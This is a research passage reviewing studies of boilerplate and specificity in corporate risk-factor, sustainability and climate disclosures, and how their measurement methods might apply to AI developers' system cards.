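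Competition explains some of the vagueness, as the theory of disclosure costs predicts. Companies that spent more on research and development, and presumably had more to hide from rivals, wrote less specific risk sections. The relationship is weak, however. The study estimates that one standard deviation more research spending lowered Specificity, which had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, by about 0.1 points. The company and report characteristics in the model together explained about 10% of the variation. Research spending is a crude measure of secrecy, but these figures give little support to a developer that blames competition for most of its vague wording.

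Vague risk factors can still contain important information. Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon (2023), in *Risk Factor Disclosures*, studied companies that updated their risk factors in quarterly reports. Shares of these companies later did worse than those of companies without updates, so investors had not fully reacted at the time. The delay came mainly from important updates that did not specify how the risk would affect the business. Analysts underreacted to these updates too. A company that words a serious warning vaguely may disclose it without most readers noticing.

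### Phrases that many companies share

Specificity doesn't show whether a company wrote a sentence itself or took it from a competitor. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015) measured copying in annual reports from outside the United States by looking for phrases that many companies share. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2018), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, adapted the method to American risk factors:

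1. Split every sentence into overlapping three-word phrases.
2. Mark as common any phrase that appears in between 10% and 90% of the risk sections in the same industry.
3. Call a sentence standardized if it contains at least ten common phrases, or if common phrases make up at least 10% of its phrases.
4. Divide the number of words in standardized sentences by the number of words in the section.

"This could adversely affect our business" has six words and therefore four three-word phrases, from "this could adversely" to "affect our business". If one of them is common, the share is 25% and the sentence counts as standardized. A 22-word sentence has 20 phrases, so two common ones, or 10%, are enough. An informative sentence about losing a company's largest customer could therefore count as standardized because it ends with stock wording. The main result for this measure also held with cut-offs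 of 20% and 25%.

Standardized wording and unspecific wording are fairly different, with a correlation of only 22% in the data. A company can fill a template with its own sales figures, which makes the text standardized but specific, or it can write vague text in its own words.

The Covid-19 pandemic was an unusual chance to watch boilerplate form, because no company had a stock paragraph about the disease in January 2020. *Covid-19 Risk Factors and Boilerplate Disclosure*, by Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard, examines the quarterly and annual reports of 3,000 companies from that month until the end of 2023. In *Boilerplate Risk Factors*, the law firm Allen Matkins quotes a passage that says "follow the leader" copying of the earliest disclosures produced a considerable amount of boilerplate.

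Similar wording is weaker evidence of empty disclosure during a pandemic than at other times. Lockdowns closed many businesses at once, so two restaurant chains could truthfully give the same warning. Investors still couldn't tell from the copied text which chain had enough cash to survive.

Advisers help spread this wording. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told Cazier and colleagues that his firm keeps a database of risk factors for clients to consult when drafting their own. He said the firm also stores the SEC's letters of complaint so it can estimate how likely a client's text is to attract one.

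### What judges and the SEC let pass

If investors benefit from specific risk factors, companies must have some reason to keep writing boilerplate. Cazier and colleagues looked for that reason in how courts and the SEC treat risk factors. A 1995 law gives companies some protection from shareholder lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if they published "meaningful cautionary" language with those forecasts. Congress said in the accompanying report that boilerplate would not be enough.

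The study uses judges' rulings in 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015 and records whether the judge found the company's warnings adequate. It compares these decisions with the length, specificity and standardization of 231 risk sections from the companies involved. Its analysis of the SEC uses 33,725 annual reports, 1,607 of which led to a letter about risk factors.

| Feature of the risk section | Judges | SEC |
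|---|---|---|
| Longer | Less likely to find it inadequate | No clear difference |
| Less specific | Less likely to find it inadequate | No clear difference once the model includes standardization |
| More like others in its industry | No clear difference | Slightly less likely to send a letter |

Long, generic text gave companies some protection in court. Moving from the bottom quarter to the top quarter of the sample on vagueness lowered the probability of an unfavourable ruling by 13.7%, and the same move on length lowered it by 7.6%. The result for length weakened after controlling for the topics each section covered.

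When judges rejected a company's warnings, they most often said that the company had left out an important risk. A specific warning covers fewer risks than a general one, so it is more open to that complaint. One judge supported a ruling for Motorola by noting that its risk factors were more than eight pages long. Another approved a company's text because it was "virtually identical" to language that an appeals court had already accepted.

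The protection in court came mainly from leaving out the names of people, places and organizations, whereas Hope and colleagues found a clear market reaction only to figures and dates. If both results are right, companies could give investors more figures and dates with little added legal risk. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

Cazier and colleagues read 200 SEC letters and found that the most common complaint was lack of specificity. Staff asked companies to add a risk factor 57 times and to remove one only 7 times. Yet vague sections were no more likely to receive a letter. One possible reason is that staff specialize by industry and first notice text that differs from what a company's competitors write. They would then ask for specifics only after something else had caught their attention. The advantage of standardized text was small, about 0.5% between the bottom and top quarters.

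These findings don't show that boilerplate caused the decisions, as the authors acknowledge. The vague sections may have been better in other respects. The court sample also includes only companies that shareholders had sued and whose cases reached a ruling on this point, and well-written warnings may prevent many suits. But the study rules out the assumption that official guidance against boilerplate was enough to put companies that used it at a disadvantage.

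### Informative sections with uninformative passages

Campbell and colleagues found that risk sections contain information, while Choi and colleagues found a great deal of copying. Both findings can be right because the studies examined different units of text. The market studies compare whole sections across thousands of companies, and a few informative passages can make a section worth reading.

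Hope and colleagues' example of highly specific disclosure, from the vehicle-parts maker Williams Controls, also contains boilerplate. The company names its five largest customers and gives each one's share of sales for three years, starting with Volvo at 17%. It then adds that if demand for its customers' vehicles falls, demand for its own products will fall too. The customer list could change an investor's mind about the company, but the remark about demand would be true of any parts supplier. Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape* describes the same mixture more generally, with specific wording about changes in a risk or efforts to reduce it often limited to a few words or a sentence surrounded by vague text.

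A copied sentence can also be informative if some companies are more likely to include it than others. If heavily indebted companies print a standard warning about debt more often than others do, the warning is evidence of heavy debt. As with mentions of elicitation, the sentence stops being informative once every company includes it, which may already be happening. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2018), cited by Cazier and colleagues, found that the market's response to unexpected risk disclosures had declined in recent years.

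Some useful statements contain no specific words. Hope and colleagues use the floor-cleaning company Tennant as their example of low Specificity, and much of its text deserves the label. But Tennant also states that it does not use derivatives to protect itself against changes in the price of steel, oil, gas and lead. The software gives this statement a score of zero, although an investor could use it immediately.

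### How British companies write about AI

In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) tried to grade content more directly. They studied 9,821 annual reports published by 1,362 British listed companies from 2020 to early 2026. British law requires companies to describe their principal risks, and under non-binding official guidance these descriptions should be specific to the company.

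A program first picked out 24,189 passages containing terms such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT". An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, then sorted them by whether they described a risk from AI, the company's own use of it, a supplier or a past harm. For the first three of these, it also rated how substantive the passage was:

- Boilerplate could appear unchanged in any report, such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business."
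- A moderate passage names an area of risk without explaining how the harm would come about or what the company is doing, such as "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations."
- A substantive passage explains a specific mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. The authors' example has a company spending £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI law by a stated date.

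Each report then received the rating that most of its passages on the subject had, or the higher rating in a tie. The results for 2025 were:

| Subject | Reports mentioning it | Substantive | Moderate | Boilerplate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from AI | 643 | 10.4% | 78.5% | 11.0% |
| The company's use of AI | 705 | 33.8% | 55.5% | 10.8% |
| AI suppliers | 299 | 64.5% | 24.7% | 10.7% |

Suppliers score high partly because naming a supplier already satisfies part of the definition of "substantive". The most common risks concerned competition (27.4% of all reports that year), cybersecurity (25.7%) and technical or operational failures (24.2%).

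Jaworski and Sutton conclude that AI disclosure is rarely pure boilerplate, but their conclusion depends on a narrow definition of the term. Under a stricter definition, a passage is boilerplate if another company could use it by changing only the name. Their example of a moderate passage would count, because almost every company could say that AI regulation may affect its compliance obligations. By this standard, considerably more than 11% of the reports that mention AI risk would probably be mostly boilerplate.

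The share of reports mentioning AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, while the share with a substantive rating rose from 0.3% to 4.3%. The paper emphasizes that the gap widened from 2.5 points to 36.9, but the two shares grew by roughly the same factor, and since 2023 about one in ten reports that mention AI risk has been substantive. The gap widened because mentions became more common, not because the typical mention got worse. Counting mentions would have overestimated the amount of substantive disclosure by a factor of five to ten, depending on the year, but given roughly the right growth over the whole period. The growth comparison is loose because the 0.3% for 2020 represents only about three reports.

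The 4.3% may also underestimate how many reports contain anything substantive about AI risk. A report with two substantive passages and three moderate ones is rated moderate. This rule makes sense for describing a typical passage, but a reader who wants to know about one important danger may need only one good paragraph.

To check the sorting, a person labelled 474 passages from 15 companies. The AI model found 97% of the passages about risk, and 82% of the passages it labelled as risk were about risk. It was much less reliable at identifying the kind of risk, where its labels overlapped with the person's by an average of 0.33, on a scale where 1 means that both chose the same labels. The person then reviewed every disagreement while seeing the model's answer, which may have made the final agreement higher than it would have been between two independent readers.

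The paper's main conclusion depends on the substantiveness rating, but the validation reports no agreement figures for that rating. Jaworski and Sutton call it an approximate indicator and accept that a human expert might draw the line between moderate and substantive differently. The labelled passages came only from large companies' 2023 and 2024 reports, so the model's accuracy on small companies' reports is unknown.

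The study's main caveat is that it measures what companies write, not how well they manage AI. The model labelled passages in only seven reports as describing harm from AI, and on inspection only four described an incident that had actually happened. British companies probably had more than four such incidents in those six years.

### From annual reports to system cards

Some of these methods would transfer easily to system cards. Researchers could rate passages as boilerplate, moderate or substantive, and there are few enough cards to do this by hand. They could also compare each card with the developer's previous one to find paragraphs that stayed the same across several models. A repeated paragraph may still be accurate if it describes a test, but it is worth checking if it draws the same conclusion about a more capable model.

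Shared phrases would be harder to use to identify boilerplate among the 13 developers in the 2025 transparency index, because a phrase would pass the 10% cut-off if only two of them used it. The small sample also makes it harder to relate wording to outcomes. With 13 developers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, whereas 0.02 is enough with 14,865 annual reports. An effect as small as the one Hope and colleagues found would be undetectable among AI developers.

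Share prices also cannot replace readers' judgment of a system card. A card usually comes out with a new model, so if Google's shares rise that day, investors may be reacting to the product, its price or a rival's announcement. Even if they reacted only to the card, the change in share price would reflect what they thought it meant for profits. A model that could help someone make a weapon might endanger the public without making the company less valuable.

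The findings about courts apply only partly to system cards. The 1995 law protects forecasts, while a system card mostly describes tests the developer has already run, so the developer has less to gain from a warning that covers every possible future. The SEC's habits are a closer parallel, because people who grade system cards also read many similar documents in a row and could easily come to treat the industry's usual paragraph on elicitation as the standard for an acceptable one.

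The Specificity measure would need changes before anyone applied it to safety testing. Its seven categories include percentages but not plain numbers, so "120 questions" and "50,000 tokens" would not count. A developer could score well with "On 4 March 2026, our London and Boston offices began a \$2 million review with Northgate Biosecurity" (an invented company), but would score zero with "The model gave working instructions in most of our tests", even though only the second sentence reports a test result.

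Also counting plain numbers would fix only part of this, because a text can contain many numbers and still omit the most important one. A program that counts numbers would have rated Google's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro highly, although the chart left out the human scores. Graders noticed the omission because their list included a human comparison.

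## Quantity and quality in sustainability reporting

Studies of risk factors mostly judge a text by how investors and analysts respond to it. Sustainability reports cover environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, from carbon emissions to workplace safety and the makeup of the board. Outsiders can sometimes also check what a company wrote in these reports against what it did, such as how many tonnes of toxic chemicals it released.

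Nearly 99% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, published a sustainability report in 2023, up from fewer than 20% in 2011, according to *Topics That Matter* by Thewissen, Shrestha and colleagues. Managers in the United States still decide most of the content. When a company hires auditors for its report, they often focus more on its internal processes than on whether its statements are true.

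### What an ESG disclosure score counts

An ESG disclosure score, usually from 0 to 100, shows how much of a standard list of information a company has published and in how much detail. Krawczyk and Kokot-Stępień explain in *Quality of Knowledge in Sustainability Reports* that the list includes both figures, such as greenhouse-gas emissions, and descriptions, such as an anti-corruption policy. A heavy polluter can earn a high score by reporting its pollution fully. Many of the agencies that produce these scores also sell ESG ratings, which grade how well a company manages its risks, and the two are easy to confuse.

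NTU's *Making Sense of Sustainability Reports* cites signalling theory, which predicts that companies with a good record will publish more. This gives people a reason to treat the amount of disclosure as a sign of good conduct, but a company with a bad record may also publish more, to repair its reputation. Researchers have to find out which motive is stronger, and their answer depends heavily on how they measure disclosure.

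### Seven measures of the same reports

Helfaya and Whittington (2018), in *Does Designing Environmental Sustainability Disclosure Quality Measures make a difference?*, applied seven measures to the 2010–11 sustainability reports of 74 companies in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms. They used a checklist of 32 environmental items. The table shows how three of the companies ranked, with 1 as the best.

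| What the measure counts | GlaxoSmithKline | Scottish & Southern Energy | Hammerson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the report's pages about the environment | 68 | 9 | 4 |
| Number of such pages, compared with other companies | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Share of the 32 items mentioned | 6 | 48 | 1 |
| Average depth of the items mentioned | 1 | 49 | 14 |
| All 32 items, each scored for depth | 5 | 50 | 1 |
| Pages, range of items and depth combined | 3 | 14 | 2 |
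| Content, credibility and presentation combined | 15 | 56 | 1 |

GlaxoSmithKline ranked 4th on one measure of quantity and 68th on the other, because it wrote many pages about the environment but they made up a small part of its report. The ranks of more than half of the companies changed by at least 30 places depending on the measure. Ranks were more consistent at the top and bottom. The property company Hammerson was near the top on almost all of the measures, and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems was near the bottom.

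Counting the items mentioned ranked companies in almost the same order as grading those items for depth, which seems to support presence indicators. The third measure in the table is a plain coverage score, and the fifth gives each item from 0 to 4 points for depth: 1 for a general remark, 2 for a detailed description, 3 for figures and 4 for figures with a benchmark. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.992, and 67 of the 74 companies moved no more than five places between them.

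The averages suggest why. Companies mentioned 71% of the items on average and earned 70% of the available depth points, so a typical item that they mentioned must have earned about

$$\frac{0.70}{0.71}\times 4\approx 3.9$$

points out of 4. On the measure of average depth, which uses a three-point scale, the mean was 2.8. These two figures don't quite fit together, since 2.8 on the shorter scale should correspond to at most about 3.7 on the longer one. But both imply that when these companies mentioned an item, they nearly always gave figures.

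A coverage score works well under that condition. System cards do not meet it, at least on elicitation, because Reed and colleagues found that developers mention elicitation without giving the basic details. The correlation of 0.992 therefore describes how large British companies wrote in 2011 and can't be applied to AI developers. Average depth, which does not reward a company for covering more items, correlated with coverage at only 0.57.

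Helfaya and Whittington prefer the last measure in the table, which Helfaya helped to develop. Its weights come from a survey of 86 people who prepare reports and 177 who use them. A company can earn 31 of the 100 points for credibility by following outside reporting guidelines and including a third party's assurance. At least half of the companies received all 31, while Scottish & Southern Energy received none and fell to 56th.

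Companies' final ranks correlated more strongly with their credibility points (0.87) than with their content points (0.76). The most elaborate measure of quality thus depends heavily on two items that a company can satisfy with a yes. The study shows that the choice of measure matters but not which measure is right, because it does not compare any of them with companies' conduct or with what readers learned.

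### Disclosure scores beside other measures of quality

In a 2026 conference paper, Krawczyk and Kokot-Stępień compared ESG scores with their own Quality of Knowledge Index, which averages marks for relevance, completeness, comparability and clarity. They found a correlation of 0.29 across 14 of the 20 companies in the WIG20, the main index of the Warsaw stock exchange. They conclude from this that ESG scores reflect the extent of disclosure more than its quality.

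The evidence is too weak for that. With 14 companies, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.28 to 0.71, and leaving out a single company, the coal producer JSW, reduces the correlation to about 0.15. More seriously, the scores are risk ratings from the agency Sustainalytics subtracted from 100, not disclosure scores. They mostly reflect how exposed a company's business is to ESG problems. The video-game developer CD Projekt came first and JSW last, as one would expect from what they sell.

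*Comparing the Informativeness of Sustainability Disclosures versus ESG Disclosure Ratings* (Eng, Fikru and Vichitsarawong, 2022) uses Bloomberg disclosure scores for over 2,600 American companies and a database that sorts each company's disclosures into metrics, text tailored to the company, and boilerplate. Companies with higher scores had higher market values. Metrics and tailored text added information beyond the score, while boilerplate was associated with lower market values and share prices.

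This is good evidence that a disclosure score can be informative and still miss differences that matter to investors. It does not prove that boilerplate lowers a company's value, because a struggling company may have fewer good figures to publish.

### Longer text, more boilerplate

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Global Evolution of Environmental and Social Disclosure in Annual Reports*, studied how disclosure changed across more than 210,000 annual reports published from 2001 to 2020 by 24,271 companies in 30 countries and regions. They took a vocabulary from the main reporting frameworks and used software to add words with similar meanings. They then counted the words in every sentence that used this vocabulary, and measured how many of those sentences contained stock phrases and how specific the sentences were.

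Environmental and social text became more than six times as long, reaching a median of over 1,700 words in 2020. The share of sentences with boilerplate rose from 3.6% to over 12.5%, and specificity fell slightly. In an article for ECGI, a corporate-governance research institute, the authors attribute most of the added length to boilerplate.

Their figures imply a much smaller share. If the text in 2001 had a length of 1, the text in 2020 had a length of 6. Assuming all sentences are equally long, boilerplate grew from 0.036 to $6\times0.125=0.75$, which is about 0.71 of the 5 units added, or one-seventh. The rest of the text grew more than fivefold. If specificity fell only slightly, the 2020 text also contained several times as many specific details as the 2001 text, though readers had to read much more to find them.

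Some of this text may have moved from one document to another. Thewissen and colleagues found that the number of sentences in American companies' separate ESG reports has fallen since 2008. A study that counts only annual reports would record an increase in disclosure even if a company had copied its climate section from an earlier ESG report. The same could happen when an AI developer moves test results from a system card to a risk report.

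*Environmental and Social Disclosure Has Evolved Around the World* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), a summary by the same authors, reports that companies wrote more and used less generic language after adopting a voluntary framework such as the Global Reporting Initiative, but that text became more generic after legal mandates. The authors accept that companies may have adopted a framework because they already wanted to report better.

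They also found that adopters' text became more similar from year to year, which they count as an improvement because consistent reports are easier to compare. But a company that reprinted its previous report without reconsidering it would produce the same result.

### Hard items and soft claims

A hard item is one an outsider could check, such as the tonnes of a chemical that a factory released. A soft item is difficult to verify, such as a statement that the company cares about nature. *Does environmental reporting reflect environmental performance?*, a study of Chinese companies in polluting industries, measures the nature of disclosure as the ratio of hard items to all items. Adding empty assurances makes a report longer but lowers this ratio.

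In *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008) scored the voluntary disclosures of 191 companies in the five most polluting American industries. Companies with better environmental performance disclosed more, as economic theories of disclosure predict.

By contrast, companies shamed into disclosing by bad press tended to give more soft information and might not improve their conduct, according to Sustainability Reports' *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most, Says New Study from UofT's Rotman School*. Both motives seem to have been present in the same industries. A total that adds hard and soft items would therefore mix companies reporting a good record with companies trying to repair a bad reputation.

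### Vague promises and later emissions

Promises are harder to classify than facts because nobody can check them when the company makes them. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, look at whether a promise is precise enough to check later. Their measure is

$$\text{cheap talk index}=\frac{\text{non-specific climate commitments}}{\text{all climate commitments}}.$$

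"We aim to shrink our footprint" is non-specific, and "We will cut emissions by 40% from their 2019 level by 2030" is specific (both are invented). A company with six promises of the first kind and two of the second has an index of 75%. Because the index measures vagueness rather than ambition, the company could lower it to 60% by adding two precise but trivial promises, such as replacing the light bulbs in one office by June.

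Bingler and colleagues did the sorting with ClimateBERT, a language model given extra training on about two million paragraphs of climate text. In a presentation of the work, they describe applying it to 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020, by companies in an index of large firms from developed countries. They then compared companies that took part in three climate initiatives with those that did not.

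| Initiative | What it involves | Difference in cheap talk index |
|---|---|---|
| Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) | The company publicly supports a set of recommended disclosures | 3.9 points higher |
| Science Based Targets initiative | The company announces an emissions target that a third party verifies | No clear difference |
| Climate Action 100+ | Investors press the company directly | 3.6 points lower |

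These figures control for companies' finances, country, industry and year. A public statement of support is easy to make and may leave the company's work unchanged, which would be decoupling. Investors who keep asking one company about its plans are harder to satisfy with a slogan. But these investors chose which companies to press, so some of the difference may have existed before they started.

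The TCFD result seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that voluntary frameworks are associated with less generic text, but the two studies measured different things. Lin and colleagues looked at all environmental and social sentences and at companies that used a reporting framework. Bingler and colleagues looked only at climate promises, and a company could support the TCFD without reporting the way it recommends.

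Over the full period from 2010 to 2020, the cheap talk index had no clear relationship with changes in emissions. From 2017 to 2020, total emissions grew faster at companies with more cheap talk. These totals include emissions by suppliers and customers, which are often estimates. For emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, the relationship was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. The recent pattern is worth taking seriously, but the evidence is inconsistent across periods and emissions measures.

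Companies with more bad publicity about the environment also used more cheap talk, and those that used more cheap talk received more bad publicity the following year. A company could be covering up poor conduct with vague promises, or reporters could be looking harder at companies already in trouble.

### When more disclosure brings more disagreement

*ESG Reporting Divergence* says that Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. Informative reports might be expected to increase agreement, but this finding suggests that the extra information left the agencies more to interpret.

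Disclosure can increase disagreement between rating agencies even when it is informative. Suppose a company publishes nothing about injuries at work, and three agencies all give it zero because they share a rule that missing data scores zero. The company then reports four injuries per million hours worked. One agency compares this with the industry average and gives 70, another compares it with the previous year and gives 40, and the third gives 55, marking the company down for having no target. The agencies now disagree more, although everyone knows more about the company.

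Thewissen and colleagues measured a different kind of disagreement, the spread in financial analysts' forecasts of a company's profits. They studied 7,565 separate ESG reports by 1,715 American companies from 1998 to 2023, using software to sort every sentence into one of 30 topics. Reports with more on the environment were associated with a narrower spread of forecasts, and those with more on social matters were associated with a wider one. The amount written about governance had no clear association with the spread.

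They attribute this partly to specificity. Environmental sentences contained an average of 0.95 names or numbers, social sentences 0.84 and governance sentences 0.62. But by that reasoning, governance text should have caused the most disagreement, and it didn't. Standard units may matter more than the number of specific details, since two companies' carbon emissions are easier to compare than their work with local charities.

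The same study asked whether a report can cover too many topics. The estimated effect of covering $T$ topics on the spread of forecasts was

$$-0.042\,T+0.001\,T^2,$$

which falls at first and then rises. The lowest point is at $T=0.042/(2\times0.001)=21$ topics. The average report covered 24, so on this estimate many companies would have done better to cover fewer. In other words, informativeness has a concave relationship with breadth: it rises, flattens and then falls.

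The figure of 21 is very uncertain because the squared term is rounded to 0.001. The unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0015, which moves the turning point from 42 topics, more than the list contains, to 14. A quadratic curve also has to turn somewhere, even if the true benefit only levels off. *The thematic content of ESG reports* used share prices and trading data and found a similar curve across 1,667 reports, but it seems to be an earlier version of the same project, so it adds little independent support. It is safer to conclude that the first topics help more than the last ones.

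The topics in first reports explained more of the spread in analysts' forecasts than the topics in later ones. Thewissen and colleagues suggest that companies repeat much of their text in later years. If system cards follow this pattern, a developer's first card could deserve more attention than its tenth, unless the tenth covers a model with new abilities.

### Why the results conflict

Other studies do link longer reports to better conduct. Kaur, Liu and colleagues, in *ESG Disclosure Quality and Performance*, studied the 200 companies in Australia's main share index from 2013 to 2021. Companies with better ESG performance published longer text, and their environmental and social sections were easier to read. The authors suggest that poor performers use short, complicated reports to hide their performance.

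*Measuring corporate environmental performance* (2010) found that, among 15 chemical companies, those with the most advanced reporting and environmental management tended to release more toxic chemicals and break more environmental rules. According to *Environmental social and governance reporting in China*, a 2002 study by Patten also found that worse performers disclosed more.

Company size could lead to either result. *Factors influencing the quality of corporate environmental disclosure* (Brammer and Pavelin, 2008) found high-quality disclosure mainly among larger companies and in industries closely connected with the environment. Large companies can afford staff to write reports, and they also pollute more in total because they produce more. The four companies below are invented.

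| Company | Sales | Pages | Emissions (tonnes) | Tonnes per $1 million of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 billion | 20 | 100,000 | 100 |
| B | $1 billion | 30 | 100,000 | 100 |
| C | $10 billion | 100 | 800,000 | 80 |
| D | $10 billion | 120 | 800,000 | 80 |

If companies of the same size had the same emissions however much they wrote, a researcher could still find that companies with longer reports pollute more in total but less per dollar of sales. Both results would come entirely from comparing large companies with small ones.

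The choice of disclosure measure adds to the conflict. Kaur and colleagues treat length as a sign of quality, while Lin and colleagues treat it as quantity and measure quality separately. A long, vague report could therefore rate as high quality under the first approach and low quality under the second.

Circular scoring is harder to spot. Researchers usually measure sustainability performance with agencies' ratings, according to NTU, and agencies rely partly on what companies publish. Suppose disclosure $D$ and real conduct $P$ are unrelated and vary equally, and an agency's rating is $0.3D+0.7P$. The correlation between disclosure and the rating will still be

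$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2+0.7^2}}\approx 0.39.$$

A researcher could report this as evidence that open companies behave better, although in the example they don't. Because measured pollution avoids most of this problem, studies that use it deserve more weight than studies that use ratings. Measuring pollution doesn't remove the effect of company size, so a study needs both an independent measure of conduct and a comparison between similar companies.

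### Running the tests on system cards

Researchers could run several of these tests on AI developers' documents now, while others would need data that nobody has collected.

| Test | Data needed | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare coverage with depth | A presence score and STREAM grades for the same cards | Yes |
| Follow boilerplate over time | Original versions of each developer's successive cards and risk reports | Yes |
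| Measure vague promises | Commitments from cards and safety policies, sorted by hand | Yes |
| Compare hard items with conduct | Outside tests of released models, or inside reviews of the developer's testing | Partly |
| Measure disagreement among readers | Separate estimates by several experts who read the same card | Yes, with recruited experts |
| Find the best number of subjects | Several hundred comparable cards | No |

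The first test would show whether presence scores are a good substitute for adequacy grades. Researchers should report the average depth of the items each card mentions as well as a total, because a card that covers many items shallowly can still get a high total. If nearly every mention came with details, as in the British reports, researchers could use presence indices instead of grading each item. If not, the test would identify the items that developers most often mention without details.

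For the test over time, researchers would have to treat all of a developer's documents about a model as one text, so that moving a section between documents would not count as adding or removing it. They should also report the number of specific statements alongside the percentage of boilerplate, because if a developer doubles a card's length by adding boilerplate, the percentage rises even though the card keeps all its old details.

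A cheap talk index for AI safety would compare vague promises, such as "We will continue to invest in safeguards", with specific ones, such as "We will publish our biology results within 30 days of release" (both invented). Researchers could then check whether developers kept the specific promises. They would have to record the vague ones too, because a developer that never commits to anything definite cannot break a promise, and so would do well on a simple count of broken promises.

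The comparison with conduct is the hardest to apply to system cards. A report of toxic releases describes the harm itself, whereas most hard items in a system card describe a test. A developer may test a dangerous model well and report the results honestly, so a detailed card about an alarming result is not evidence of bad conduct. Researchers would need to decide whether to measure how safe the model is or how carefully the developer tested it.

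Outsiders could assess the safety of released models by sending each one the same harmful requests and recording how often it gives useful help. Reviewers would need inside access to judge the quality of testing. A developer's grade on a safety index would be a poor substitute for either assessment if the index relied on the same documents.

Developer size would also distort this comparison. Large developers have more people to write cards, and tend to have more capable models and more users trying to misuse them. A count of harmful incidents might make the developer with the most thorough reports look the most dangerous. Comparing each developer's successive models would help, but developers grow and change their methods between models. It would be better to compare models of similar ability as well, though this would leave researchers with fewer cases.

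In the test of disagreement, experts should estimate something that outsiders can measure later, such as a model's score on an independent virology test. Researchers could then check whether the extra detail made the estimates more accurate, even if it also made them more varied. Without that measurement, a card that misled every expert in the same way would look better than one that led to useful disagreement.

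## Experiments on people who read and write disclosures

Researchers who study published documents have difficulty separating the effect of vague wording from other differences between the companies that use it and those that don't. Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning the wording at random. Researchers have run such experiments with small investors who read about business risks, and related studies with people who write AI documentation. The results help show whether readers discount boilerplate and whether a template makes what people write more informative.

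### Investors who read a vague or a specific warning

Arikan (2021), in *The effect of boilerplate language on nonprofessional investors’ judgments*, recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and analysed the answers of 170. Participants read about a fictional online travel agency, HiddenEscapes, and then one of two versions of its warning about competition.

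| Subject | Vague version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Rival agencies | Other online travel agencies | The same, with FarEscapes and ExclusiveEscapes as examples |
| Other websites | Providers of travel information | Search engines that offer itineraries and recommendations |
| Customers whom traditional agencies reach more easily | "Certain customers" | Elderly customers |
| What richer rivals do | Improve their brand recognition | Advertise on television |

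Both versions ended with the same prediction that competition would probably reduce revenue. Some participants had first read a short magazine article about intense competition among travel websites. Everyone rated their willingness to invest, the seriousness of the risk and the management's credibility from 1 to 11. They then learned that HiddenEscapes had lost much of its market share, and rated the company again.

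| Rating | Vague | Specific | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to invest, with the article | 4.55 | 3.24 | below 0.01 |
| Willingness to invest, without the article | 4.50 | 4.59 | 0.72 |
| Seriousness of the risk | 7.73 | 8.35 | below 0.01 |
| Surprise at the bad news | 4.24 | 3.15 | below 0.01 |
| Fall in credibility after the bad news | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Fall in willingness to invest after the bad news | 1.34 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

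(The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the wording made no difference.)

Specific text raised the perceived risk. It also made people less willing to invest, but only if they had read the article. Among those who had, willingness was 1.31 points lower with the specific version than with the vague one (95% interval about 0.6 to 2.0). The wording had no clear effect on management's credibility until the bad news arrived, when readers of the vague version lowered their ratings more than readers of the specific version did.

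Arikan attributes the effect of specific text to its vividness. The vague warning covers more dangers, since "certain customers" could include business travellers as well as elderly people, but people find it easier to imagine a television advertisement than "brand recognition". Arikan compares this with an older finding that people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause, which includes terrorism. Participants rated the specific version as more vivid, and these ratings statistically accounted for part of its effect on perceived risk. However, they gave the ratings after the bad news, and the experiment did not vary vividness separately.

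The effect of the article is less certain than it appears in the table. Arikan excluded 25 people, all from the group that read the article, because they did not mention competition when asked what it was about. That group therefore contains only attentive readers, while the other also includes inattentive ones, so the difference between the two groups may be partly due to attention instead of prior knowledge. The comparison between vague and specific text within the article group is still fair, because participants answered the question before they saw either warning.

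Arikan concludes that vague warnings are less useful because people who read them were more surprised when the risk came true and corrected their judgments more. But the risk came true for every participant, and pessimistic readers are less surprised by bad news even if they are no better informed. If HiddenEscapes had kept its customers, the people who read the specific warning might have been further from the truth. The experiment shows that detail made readers more worried, but can't show whether their judgments became more accurate.

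### When detail reassures readers

*Fruitless effort?* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested statements about how a company manages a risk. In the first of two experiments, nonprofessional investors saw no such statement, a generic one or a specific one. The specific statement led to more favourable judgments than no statement, while the generic one made almost no difference. The second experiment supported this result and gave further evidence that the specific statement's length was not the cause.

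Miao and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence that readers discount boilerplate, because it compares boilerplate with no disclosure, while Arikan's participants all read some kind of warning. But Miao and colleagues' readers did not punish a company for printing a generic statement, and a presence score would have given it a point.

Detail about a safeguard reassured people, while detail about a threat worried them. Yoo and Tan (2025) found a similar reversal in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures*. Specific text made people more willing to invest when it described the causes of a risk and less willing when it described the consequences. They attribute this to how knowable the risk feels. Details about causes make an event seem possible to understand and foresee, and details about consequences make it seem less so.

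Arikan's result fits this pattern poorly. Rival companies and their advertising look like causes of a fall in revenue, yet naming them discouraged investors. The experiments used different texts, and "cause" and "consequence" may be hard to separate in a real warning. Still, the experiments together suggest that Hope and colleagues were right to ignore the direction of share-price movements.

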